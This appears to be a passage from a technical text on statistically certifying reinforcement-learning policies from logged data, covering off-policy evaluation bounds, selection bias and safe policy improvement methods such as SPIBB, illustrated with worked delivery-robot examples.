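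In experiments at $\delta = 0.05$, each policy's score was the 5th percentile of its return over test models drawn from the same posterior the method used. On an inventory problem, the method scored 458, against 454 for a weighted L1 region, 370 for an unweighted one and 0 for Hoeffding. On pest control it scored −4,577, against −5,408 for the weighted L1 region and −9,127 for Hoeffding. On RiverSwim it scored 68.5, slightly above the weighted and unweighted L1 regions (67.9 and 67.3) and well above Hoeffding (51.5). These results show that the method finds good policies if the prior is right, but the experiments didn't test what happens if it is wrong.

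Even a prior that looks neutral can distort the bound. A uniform prior over $k$ successors acts like one extra observation of each. Suppose an action has 50 possible successors, one a crash and 49 safe, and the log shows 10 crashes in 20 attempts. The prior adds one imaginary crash and 49 imaginary safe outcomes. The posterior mean for a crash is then 11/70, about 0.16, and the 95% credible lower bound on the probability of a safe outcome is 0.77, although half of the recorded attempts crashed. If the analyst instead merges the safe successors into one outcome before choosing a uniform prior, the bound from the same log is about 0.33.

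## Bounding performance directly from returns, without a model

In 200 of the logged runs, the delivery robot followed the policy under judgement, driving all the way, and 164 of those runs reached the goal. The analyst can therefore ignore the transition probabilities and treat each run as one draw of a success or a failure. The success rate is 0.82, and Hoeffding's inequality, with the whole 5% error on the lower side, gives a certified value of

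$$0.82 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 200}} \approx 0.733 .$$

Through the model, Hoeffding intervals certified only 0.637. Part of the difference arises because those intervals were two-sided, so a fair comparison uses lower bounds only:

| Formula, lower bounds only | Through the model | Directly from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.651 | 0.733 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.730 | 0.769 |

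Both methods start from the same estimate, because 182/200 × 164/182 is 164/200. The direct bound is higher because it allows for error in only one number, while the model-based bound allows for error in two and assumes both take their worst values at once.

The gap widens on longer routes. The 20-step route, with 20 failures in 2,000 visits at each step, had a certified value of about 0.685. At the same completion rate, 1,636 of 2,000 runs finish the route, and the direct Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.803.

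*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a grid where an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. With the same data, the certificates computed from returns were consistently tighter than those from interval MDPs. On a larger grid, the interval certificates became much more conservative, while those from returns stayed about as close to true performance as before. The paper attributes this to dividing the permitted error among more transitions, though for the robot, the adversary's freedom loosened the bound more.

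A direct bound also needs fewer assumptions than a model-based one. It requires independent runs of the policy being evaluated, under the same conditions, with the number of runs fixed in advance. The recorded states can be incomplete. If the log omits the robot's battery charge, a model built from it can be wrong, but 164 successes in 200 runs still gives a fair estimate of how often the policy succeeds.

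### Returns that are not just success or failure

When returns are numbers between known limits, Hoeffding's margin grows with the distance between the limits, even if the returns hardly vary. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance $\hat V$ instead. For $n$ returns between 0 and $b$ with average $\bar G$, it is

$$\bar G - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

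Suppose returns can range from 0 to 1,000 but have a standard deviation of 20. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 87 after 200 runs and 27 after 2,000, while the empirical Bernstein bound gives 47 and 5.5.

Another option is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed cumulative distribution of returns can be from the true one. For 200 runs at 95% confidence, the two differ by at most 9.6 percentage points at any return. Rounding 9.6% of the runs up to 20, the analyst replaces the best 20 returns with the lowest possible return and averages all 200 to get a lower bound on the expected return. This bound holds even if returns have no upper limit.

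*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the DKW inequality for rewards and Clopper–Pearson intervals for success probabilities. It found that many verification tools instead use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which miss the true value more often than stated.

Runs that the log cuts off early are usable if rewards are never negative, because the missing rewards could not have lowered the return. If rewards can be negative but have a known minimum, the analyst fills in the missing steps with that minimum, discounted as usual.

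### What the model does better

The weakness of the model-based method is its worst-case step; its estimate of the policy's value is at least as good as the average return. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging returns is generally inefficient, even when the policy being evaluated produced the data, while the value computed on the estimated model has the smallest possible variance in large samples. The average return also includes random variation from the starting states and the policy's own random choices, whose probabilities the analyst often knows. The robot has one starting state and makes no random choices, so its two estimates are the same.

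The model can also use fragments of runs and knowledge of shared structure, and one uncertainty set covers every policy. Direct bounds for 100 policies need runs of all 100, and each bound gets a hundredth of the permitted error. With 200 runs per policy, Hoeffding's margin rises from 0.087 to 0.138, and the analyst needs 20,000 runs. (Choosing among policies by their scores on the same data raises problems of its own.)

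Most importantly, the model can evaluate a policy that nobody has run. Doing this from returns alone requires reweighting them.

### Reweighting another policy's runs

Suppose the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ produced the log and the analyst wants the value of $\pi$. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under $\pi$ is the probability of its starting state, times $\pi(a_t|s_t)P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ for every step. Under $\pi_b$ it is the same product with $\pi_b$ in place of $\pi$. In the ratio of the two, the unknown transition probabilities cancel:

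$$W(\tau) = \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)} .$$

This is the importance weight. Multiplying each return $G(\tau)$ by its weight gives an unbiased estimate of the value of $\pi$, because

$$\sum_\tau \Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,W(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = V^\pi .$$

The second sum covers every trajectory that $\pi$ can produce, so $\pi_b$ must have a nonzero chance of taking each action that $\pi$ might take. If $\pi_b$ never takes one of these actions, the estimate leaves out the trajectories that include it. If returns are never negative, the estimate is then too low on average, so a lower bound stays valid.

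Suppose a new log has 1,000 runs in which the robot crept through the corridor with probability 0.1 and otherwise drove. It reached the corridor 900 times, crept 90 times, and succeeded in 85 of those 90. For the policy that always creeps, each of the 85 successes has weight 10 and every run that drove through the corridor has weight 0. The estimate is 850/1,000 = 0.85, close to the true 0.855.

| Method, 95% confidence | Certified value of always creeping |
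|---|---|
| Weighted returns, Hoeffding | 0.46 |
| Weighted returns, empirical Bernstein | 0.52 |
| Weighted returns, Clopper–Pearson | 0.71 |
| Through the model, Clopper–Pearson | 0.77 |

Clopper–Pearson works for the weighted returns only because they are always either 0 or 10. Even so, the model gives a better bound because it uses data on the robot's first step from all 1,000 runs, while the weighted estimate counts successes only from runs in which the robot crept.

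### Why long runs defeat the weights

If $\pi_b$ picks one of two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and $\pi$ always picks a particular one, only one sequence of actions matches $\pi$'s choices. It has weight $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, and every other sequence has weight 0. About 99% of logs of 10,000 runs contain no match, so their estimate is 0. In the rest, the estimate is about 105 times the matching run's return, or more if several runs match. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its average over all possible logs is the correct value.

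Jiang and Xie (2025) state in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if the ratio for a single step can be as large as $C$, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as $C^H$ over $H$ steps. For 20 steps, $C^H$ is about a million when $C = 2$ but only about 2.7 when $C = 1.05$, so the method can work for a policy that differs only slightly from the behaviour policy.

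Importance sampling can fail needlessly, as in an MDP with one state and two actions. A log of 10,000 runs of 20 steps contains about 100,000 trials of each action, which is plenty to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling cannot use these trials because it ignores states and relies on whole matching trajectories. But because it ignores states, it remains valid when the log does not record the full state.

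### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses weighted returns to compute a high-confidence lower bound on a policy's performance. This is difficult because Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein margins grow with the largest possible weighted return, even if no return near it ever occurs.

Their solution is to cap the weighted returns. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, choose a threshold $c$, and replace each weighted return $X_i = W_iG_i$ with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of $Y$ is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies with $c$ in place of $b$:

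$$V^\pi \;\ge\; \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

A low threshold cuts too much from the mean, while a high one makes the last term large. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so it was chosen using a twentieth of the trajectories and the bound was computed from the rest. A more general version gives each trajectory its own threshold, which helps when the trajectories come from several behaviour policies.

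The first test used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from mountain car, a benchmark in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible exceeded a billion. The best threshold was around 100.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped weights | 0.154 |
| Anderson's bound, based on DKW | 0.055 |
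| Empirical Bernstein without a cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Their second test used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, fitted to real data. At each of 20 steps the policy chose between two classes of advertisement, and the return was the number of clicks. The behaviour policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new policy about 0.086. With two million trajectories, the 95% bound for the new policy was 0.077. Three million more raised it to 0.0803, and a further million from the new policy raised it to 0.081 (printed as 0.81 in the paper, evidently by mistake).

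The paper slightly overstates its result by presenting the 0.077 as a guaranteed improvement at 95% confidence. The 0.0765 is an estimate from a million simulated runs, with a standard error of roughly 0.0003, so the margin of 0.0005 is less than two standard errors. The paper also computes three bounds as data arrive, so their error probabilities add up. Later methods fix both problems.

### Smaller weights and less noise

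**Per-decision weights** multiply each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later actions cannot affect earlier rewards. The estimate stays unbiased, and Thomas and colleagues note that per-decision weights could replace ordinary weights in their method. In the 20-step example, the largest weight is 2 for the first reward, 1,024 for the tenth and about a million for the last. If all the reward comes at the end, as it does for the robot, the estimate is the same as with ordinary weights.

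**Marginalised weights** replace the product with one ratio per step, which divides how often $\pi$ would be in that state and take that action by how often $\pi_b$ did. With one state and two actions, this ratio is never more than 2. Wang and colleagues' variance formula for the estimated model contains the squares of these ratios. In this example it gives exactly twice the variance that data from $\pi$ itself would give, however many steps there are. But how often $\pi$ would visit a state depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate the ratios. This again requires the recorded states to be complete, and the performance estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

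**Doubly robust estimators** combine weights with a prediction of the return. They start from the predicted value of $\pi$ and apply the weights only to the prediction's errors. For a single decision with reward $r$, the estimate from one run is

$$\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,\hat q(s,a') + W\left[\,r - \hat q(s,a)\,\right],$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted reward. When $\hat q$ comes from separate data and the weights are correct, the estimate is unbiased even if the prediction is poor.

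In the corridor alone, creeping succeeds 95% of the time, and the logged policy creeps with probability 0.1. Plain weighting gives 10 for a successful creep and 0 for any other run, with a variance of 8.6. With a prediction of 0.9 for creeping, a run that drives gives 0.9, a successful creep gives 1.9 and a failed one gives −8.1. The mean is 0.95 in both cases, but the prediction reduces the variance to 0.50.

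This reduction is hard to turn into a certificate. The capping argument requires nonnegative weighted returns, so values such as −8.1 break it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows that Hoeffding's inequality applies if the analyst allows for the full range, but describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations in practice. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator and often cut its mean squared error by orders of magnitude, but this does not provide a bound. Jiang and Xie add that doubly robust estimators scale with the horizon much as plain importance sampling does.

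### Betting on weighted returns

The betting argument that gave confidence sequences for transition probabilities also works for weighted returns. To test whether the policy's value could be as low as $v$, the gambler starts with 1 and bets that it is higher. After $n$ runs her capital is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,1 + \lambda_i\,(W_iG_i - v)\,\right],$$

where she sets each stake $\lambda_i$, between 0 and $1/v$, before seeing run $i$. Weighted returns are never negative, so neither is her capital. Ville's inequality therefore applies again, and the 95% lower bound is the smallest $v$ at which her capital is below 20.

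This argument does not involve the largest possible weight. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructed such bounds for contextual bandits, where each case involves a single decision, such as one treatment per patient. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended them to behaviour policies that learn during data collection, and added doubly robust estimates. The paper limits the prediction used in these estimates so that no estimate can fall below a chosen negative number, which keeps the gambler's capital positive. Its guarantees hold for finite samples and at every sample size, so the analyst can keep checking as data arrive. In a simulation with a fixed sample size, its 90% intervals were clearly narrower than those from the 2015 method.

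The plain argument applies to whole trajectories if each run counts as one decision, but over long horizons the weights still make the bound loose. When the policy being evaluated produced the log, all weights are 1. The mixture of bets used earlier for the corridor then gives a lower bound of 0.717 on the success rate for 164 successes in 200 runs. This is lower than Clopper–Pearson's 0.769, but it stays valid even if someone stopped collecting runs when the results looked good.

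Waudby-Smith and colleagues also directly bound the difference in performance between two policies. To compare a policy with the behaviour policy, the analyst bets on $(W_i-1)G_i$, whose mean is the improvement and whose value is never below −1. On the advertising data, this would have tested the claimed improvement without treating 0.0765 as exact.

### Bootstrap and conformal intervals

A bootstrap imitates the randomness of the data by resampling the log many times, re-estimating the policy's value each time, and taking a low percentile of the estimates as the lower bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) fits a model to each resample and needs far less data than importance sampling, but describes its bounds as approximate. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) resamples single transitions. Wang and colleagues cite later evidence that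 this can misstate the error because it ignores dependence within a trajectory. Their method instead generates whole new trajectories from the estimated model. They prove that its coverage approaches the stated level as the log grows, but this does not guarantee that level for a log of a given size.

Bootstrap lower bounds can be too high when the log is small. If creeping succeeds in 10 of 10 attempts, every resample contains only successes, and every trajectory generated from the estimated model also succeeds. The bootstrap lower bound is therefore 1, while the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.74.

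Conformal prediction instead gives an interval for the return of one new run. The analyst measures how far the returns of some held-out runs fall from their predictions, and makes the interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. If the new run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out errors, so the interval contains its return with probability at least 90%. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, reweight the held-out runs so that the interval applies to a policy other than the one that generated them. The guarantee holds for finite samples if the weights are exact, but coverage can fall by up to half the weights' average absolute error if they are estimated. The weights depend on a run's starting state and total return, so the analyst usually has to estimate them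 even when she knows the behaviour policy.

On an inventory problem with 20 and 40 steps, their intervals covered new returns better than a bootstrap based on importance sampling, whose coverage fell quickly as the two policies diverged. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) handles runs that never end by adding a sampled prediction of the remaining return to a few observed rewards. Its coverage guarantee is asymptotic and weakens as errors in the predictions and weights grow.

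Neither method certifies a policy's value. The delivery robot fails in 19% of runs, so an interval that covers 90% of its returns must include both 0 and 1. Conformal intervals suit cases where returns vary widely and a single bad run matters, such as one patient's treatment.

### When the behaviour policy is unknown

The finite-sample guarantees for weighted returns assume exact action probabilities. Software that picks actions at random can log them, but human operators leave only frequencies. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the judged action half the time at each of 20 steps in the same state, and the analyst estimates 0.48. Each ratio is then 4% too large, and the weighted estimate is on average 2.3 times the true value. A 95% interval around it does not account for this error. (If operators acted on something the log omits, even exact frequencies can give wrong weights.)

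The guarantee can still hold if the analyst splits the log in two. She uses one part to compute upper bounds on the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which takes up some of the permitted error probability. She then divides by these bounds when weighting the returns in the other part. If the bounds hold, the weights are never too large, so the lower bound on performance remains valid as long as returns are never negative. Over 20 steps, upper bounds that are each 4% above the true probability lower the certified value by more than half.

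Other methods avoid action probabilities. In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) compute intervals from data with unknown behaviour policies and prove both asymptotic and finite-sample results. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) applies the containment argument to a set of value functions instead of models, and requires the true function to belong to a class of smooth functions that the analyst chooses. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives finite-sample bounds from a worst case over distributions near the observed ones. The bounds narrow with the square root of the number of visits to each state. The uncertainty sets of the earlier sections don't need the behaviour policy either, so they are the simplest choice when the states are few enough to count.

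### Which method fits

| Who acted in the log | Horizon | States | Candidate policies | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judged policy, for a fixed number of runs | Any | Any number | One, or a few with their own runs | Clopper–Pearson for success; empirical Bernstein or DKW for returns | Finite-sample |
| The judged policy, with an unknown stopping rule | Any | Any number | One, or a few with their own runs | Betting bound with all weights 1 | Finite-sample, at every count |
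| Another policy with logged action probabilities | A few steps, or more if the policies nearly agree | Any number | A few, fixed in advance | Capped or betting bound on weighted returns | Finite-sample |
| Any policy, known or unknown | Long | Few enough to count visits | Any number | Uncertainty set and robust recursion | Finite-sample |
| Any policy, known or unknown | Long | Many, with shared or separate parts | Any number | Pooled or factored uncertainty set | Finite-sample if the structure is right |
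| Another policy | Long | Too many to count | A few | Bootstrap to screen the policies, then new runs of the chosen one and a direct bound | Approximate until the new runs exist |

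## Choosing a policy from the same data

Analysts often use the same log to choose a policy and then certify it. The policy that looks best in the data usually has an estimated performance above its true performance, so the certification needs care.

### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Suppose ten policies each succeed with probability 0.5, and the log has 20 runs of each. Each policy's observed success rate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten rates is 0.67 on average. The top policy ranks first partly because of luck, which will not carry over to new runs. The highest rate averages about 0.55 with 200 runs of each policy, and about 0.85 with a thousand policies and 20 runs of each.

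An ordinary confidence bound on the best-scoring policy fails for the same reason. With 20 runs, a 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound exceeds 0.5 if at least 15 succeed. If every policy's true success rate is 0.5, this happens 2.1% of the time for one policy chosen in advance, but 19% of the time for the best of ten.

Finding the optimal policy on the estimated model is also a choice among many policies. Suppose that each morning exactly one of two doors is open, each with probability 0.5, so "always go left" and "always go right" each succeed half the time. The optimal policy on the estimated model uses whichever door was open more often in the log, and its estimated success probability is above 0.5 unless the doors tied. If the log covers an odd number of mornings, the doors cannot tie, so the estimate is too high in every possible log.

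Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves that more data does not always solve the problem. He minimises cost, so a safe bound is an upper bound. In his example, the optimal cost computed on the empirical distribution is a valid upper bound on the chosen policy's true cost with probability 0.5 for any odd number of samples. The probability is 0.75 for two samples and falls towards 0.5 for larger even numbers. The computed cost is therefore not a valid bound at any confidence level above 75%, whatever the sample size. The error shrinks with more data, but the computed cost is still below the true cost about half the time. The worst-case cost over a suitable uncertainty set is a valid bound at any confidence level the analyst chooses, and Ramani shows that it also approaches the best attainable cost as data accumulate.

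### Three ways to keep the guarantee

The containment guarantee covers every policy at once, so the analyst can rely on it however she picked hers. She divides the permitted error among state-action pairs instead of policies. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are 40 pairs but about a million deterministic policies. However, the adversary's extra freedom lowers the guaranteed performance, by about 0.12 on the earlier 20-step route.

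She can instead choose a policy using one part of the log and certify it on the rest. The test runs didn't influence the choice, so a direct bound applies as if she had fixed the policy in advance. She should split the log by whole runs, because the steps within a run are dependent. If the first policy fails and she tests another on the same runs, she has to correct for testing two candidates.

The third way is to use all the data both to choose a policy and to evaluate it, and to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates, including any discarded after a quick look at the results.

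Suppose there are 200 runs of each candidate, and the winner succeeds in 164 of them. If she splits the runs in half, suppose it succeeds in 82 of the 100 test runs. The 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bounds are:

| Candidates | All runs, corrected for the number | Separate test half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.745 |
| 1,000 | 0.696 | 0.745 |

In this example, the correction gives a better bound than splitting the data for up to six candidates. Splitting also makes her more likely to pick a worse policy, because she has only half the data to choose with. The table does not include this effect.

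*SNPL* (2025) describes a way to make the correction less conservative. The method adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the threshold the bound must pass, so the choice depends less on chance variation in the data. It then corrects the bounds of the candidates that pass, and returns the old policy if none passes after the correction.

(A Bayesian guarantee such as the percentile criterion needs none of these repairs if its prior is right.)

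### Robust baseline regret

Often the question is whether a new policy is better than the one in use. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the old policy $\pi_b$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(D)} \left( V^\pi_P - V^{\pi_b}_P \right).$$

The old policy scores 0, so the maximum is never negative. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the solution performs at least as well as the old policy.

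Using the same model $P$ for both values in the formula makes a large difference. Suppose the robot's old policy drives all the way, and the new one drives from the start but creeps through the corridor. The analyst has enough corridor data to treat the success probabilities there, 0.90 for driving and 0.95 for creeping, as exact, but she knows only that the first step succeeds with probability between 0.854 and 0.950. A test that evaluates the policies separately compares the new policy's worst case, 0.854 × 0.95 = 0.811, with the old policy's best case, 0.950 × 0.90 = 0.855, and rejects the change. But both policies take the same first step, so if it succeeds with probability $p$, the new policy is better by $0.05p$, which is at least 0.042.

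Petrik and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the new policy gains a certain 1 and then both policies take the same uncertain step, worth anything from −10 to +10. The new policy is better by exactly 1 on every model, but it fails the separate test because its worst case is −9 and the old policy's best case is +10. The old policy would fail the same test against itself, since its own worst case is −10.

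The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the data show that one of two changes improves performance by 1 and the other has no effect, but not which is which. Either change alone has a guaranteed improvement of 0, while choosing between them by a coin toss has a guaranteed expected improvement of 0.5.

The problem is also NP-hard, even with a rectangular uncertainty set and only one given policy to evaluate. In the ordinary robust recursion, the adversary picks the distribution with the lowest value in each state. Here the adversary has two aims, to lower the new policy's return and to raise the old policy's. In a state where both policies take the same action, it must pick one distribution for both aims. Which aim matters more there depends on how often each policy reaches that state, and this depends on the adversary's choices in other states.

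The difficulty disappears if the old policy's transition probabilities are known exactly, because the old policy's value is then a constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust one. Petrik and colleagues approximate this case by setting the error to zero for every action the old policy takes, on the grounds that the old policy usually produced the log. In a test on trading energy with a battery, where only the price movements were uncertain, this approximation gave the best results in most cases. But it ignores real errors, so the policy it produces still has to be certified.

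### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

A simpler method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019. The analyst sets a threshold $N_\wedge$. If a state-action pair appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the log, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest value under the estimated model, among those that appear at least $N_\wedge$ times.

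Suppose the old policy drives through the corridor 60% of the time, creeps 30% of the time and takes a side passage 10% of the time. The log records these actions 120, 60 and 20 times, and the threshold is 50. The new policy still takes the side passage 10% of the time, because 20 is below the threshold, and it creeps the other 90% of the time if that looks better than driving.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, state the guarantee in full. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

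$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \left( V^{\pi}_{\hat P} - V^{\pi_b}_{\hat P} \right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of a policy, and $\hat P$ is the estimated model. The first term allows for estimation error, and its factor $2^{|S|}$ comes from Weissman's inequality. The second is the improvement on the estimated model. If that improvement is larger than the error term, $\zeta$ is negative and the new policy is certifiably better. Otherwise the guarantee only limits how much worse it can be.

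The method requires the old policy's action probabilities. If the analyst has to estimate them from $N$ runs, Simão and colleagues add a further loss to the guarantee, proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 25 states, five actions and 10,000 runs, this loss is about 28% of the largest possible return, and the error probability rises by 5 percentage points. In their experiments, the method worked almost as well with estimated probabilities as with the true ones.

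### How many visits the proofs require

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated the threshold for a small benchmark called Wet Chicken. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, and has to start again if it goes over. There are 25 states and five actions, and returns lie between 0 and 80. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy is at most 8 worse than the old one, SPIBB needs 1,832,114 visits to a state-action pair before it may change anything there. (The formula printed in the paper omits a square on $V_{\max}$, but the number evidently includes it.)

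In their performance experiments, Scholl and colleagues used a threshold of 7 on this benchmark and 10 on another, because those values worked best. Putting 7 into the formula gives an error term above 4,000, about fifty times the range of possible returns. SPIBB often finds good policies with a hand-set threshold, but its theorem then guarantees nothing about their performance.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the requirement by removing the factor $2^{|S|}$. It treats each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, asking whether the run went to the first possible successor, then, if not, whether it went to the second, and so on. Because each question has only two outcomes, the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. Only the proof uses this conversion, and the algorithm stays the same. A second version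 replaces Weissman's inequality with an interval from the beta distribution. It assumes a uniform prior on each probability, so its confidence is, strictly speaking, Bayesian.

The table shows the results of applying the published formulas to a problem with 100 states, four actions, $V_{\max}=1$ and a discount factor of 0.95. The new policy must be no more than 0.1 worse, with 90% confidence, and the calculation ignores any estimated improvement. The last row uses the decision-point method, explained below.

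| Method | Visits needed per changed state-action pair |
|---|---|
| SPIBB | 100 million |
| Yes-or-no questions, Weissman | 21 million |
| Yes-or-no questions, beta interval | 16 million |
| Decision points | 330,000 |

Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call such numbers infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they set a threshold by hand, computed its $\zeta$, and ran SPIBB with the lower thresholds that their own bounds allow for the same $\zeta$. On a 25-state grid, the policy then began to improve with about half as much data.

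Knowledge of the system can help more. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the visits to state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities, so more pairs pass the threshold. Before looking at any data, they also remove any action whose value under the best-case transitions is lower than another action's value under the worst-case transitions, because no optimal policy uses it. This comparison only requires knowing which transitions are possible. Together these steps reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Pooling is again safe only if the probabilities really are shared.

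These numbers are large because the guarantee must cover every possible change in a model of any shape. Testing a single change, fixed in advance, takes far less data. Suppose creeping through the corridor succeeded in 950 of 1,000 attempts and driving in 900 of 1,000. Clopper–Pearson intervals with a total error probability of 5% put the success probability above 0.934 for creeping and below 0.918 for driving. The first step is the same for both policies, so switching to creeping is a certified improvement.

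### Comparing each change with the old policy's returns

Another line of work avoids the estimated model and asks, at each decision, whether the change is better than what the old policy would have done. Let $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the old policy afterwards. Then

$$V^\pi - V^{\pi_b} = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[\, Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s) \,\right],$$

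where $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under the new policy. To see why, imagine switching to the new policy one step at a time: each switched step adds the difference in brackets. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if no decision loses more than $\varepsilon$, the new policy is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse. The analyst can estimate both terms in the brackets by averaging recorded returns.

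The identity also repairs the faulty safety proof of Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes proposed in 2019. Soft-SPIBB has no hard threshold. It allows changes anywhere, but they must be smaller for more uncertain actions. The proof assumed that the uncertainty at the next step is, on average, less than $1/\gamma$ times the current uncertainty. Scholl and colleagues showed that this is often false. If a state leads to two successors with equal probability, each has about half as many visits, so its uncertainty is about 1.41 times as large. At a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is only about 1.05. On a benchmark of random MDPs, they never found the assumption to hold everywhere for a discount factor above 0.6.

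Their corrected version also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average recorded return at least as high as that of the old policy's actions. The proof needs independent returns for each state-action pair, and returns from overlapping stretches of one long run are not independent.

On Wet Chicken, the old policy scored 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. With a million recorded steps, the corrected method averaged 32.1 over the worst 1% of experiments using Hoeffding's inequality, and 35.4 using an empirical Bernstein bound. The certified value was 21.5 in both cases, 8 below the old policy's score. DUIPI certified 37.6 and scored 38.0, but it relies on an approximate variance and a normal distribution. All the bounds held in all 10,000 experiments.

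Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, change fewer decisions. Their method recommends an action only if the log has at least $N_\wedge$ visits to it and its average return is at least the old policy's average in that state. Everywhere else it outputs "defer", and whoever was in charge before decides. The analyst therefore doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities. This is useful because, unlike Simão and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB did clearly worse when it had to estimate them. The new policy is worse than the old one by at most

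$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}},$$

where $C$ is the number of state-action pairs with at least $N_\wedge$ visits. Which pairs reach the threshold can depend on the recorded outcomes, so for a strict guarantee it is safer to use the number of all pairs, as the table above does. If 20 of 400 pairs pass and $\delta = 0.1$, this makes the bound 25% larger.

They also applied a version for continuous states to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using a threshold of 50. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time and was the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. That value is an off-policy estimate, not a certificate. In the setting of the table, a threshold of 50 would give a bound of about eight times $V_{\max}$. The recommendations are still useful because there are few enough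 for a doctor to review each one.

### When the old policy is itself unsafe

If the old policy sometimes takes a dangerous action that the log rarely shows, SPIBB has to keep taking it just as often. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a shield that filters actions. They build an interval MDP from the log and compute, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. They remove every action whose probability is too low and run SPIBB on the rest. The analyst has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

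The shield does not count risks that the policy has already taken, so it does not bound the total risk of a run. Suppose the required probability is 0.9, and each of 20 steps offers a safe path and a shortcut with a 5% chance of a crash. The shield allows the shortcut every time, because the robot could take only safe paths afterward and so still have a 95% chance of finishing. A policy that takes all 20 shortcuts completes about 36% of its runs. The analyst should therefore also compute the finished policy's robust value on the same interval MDP.

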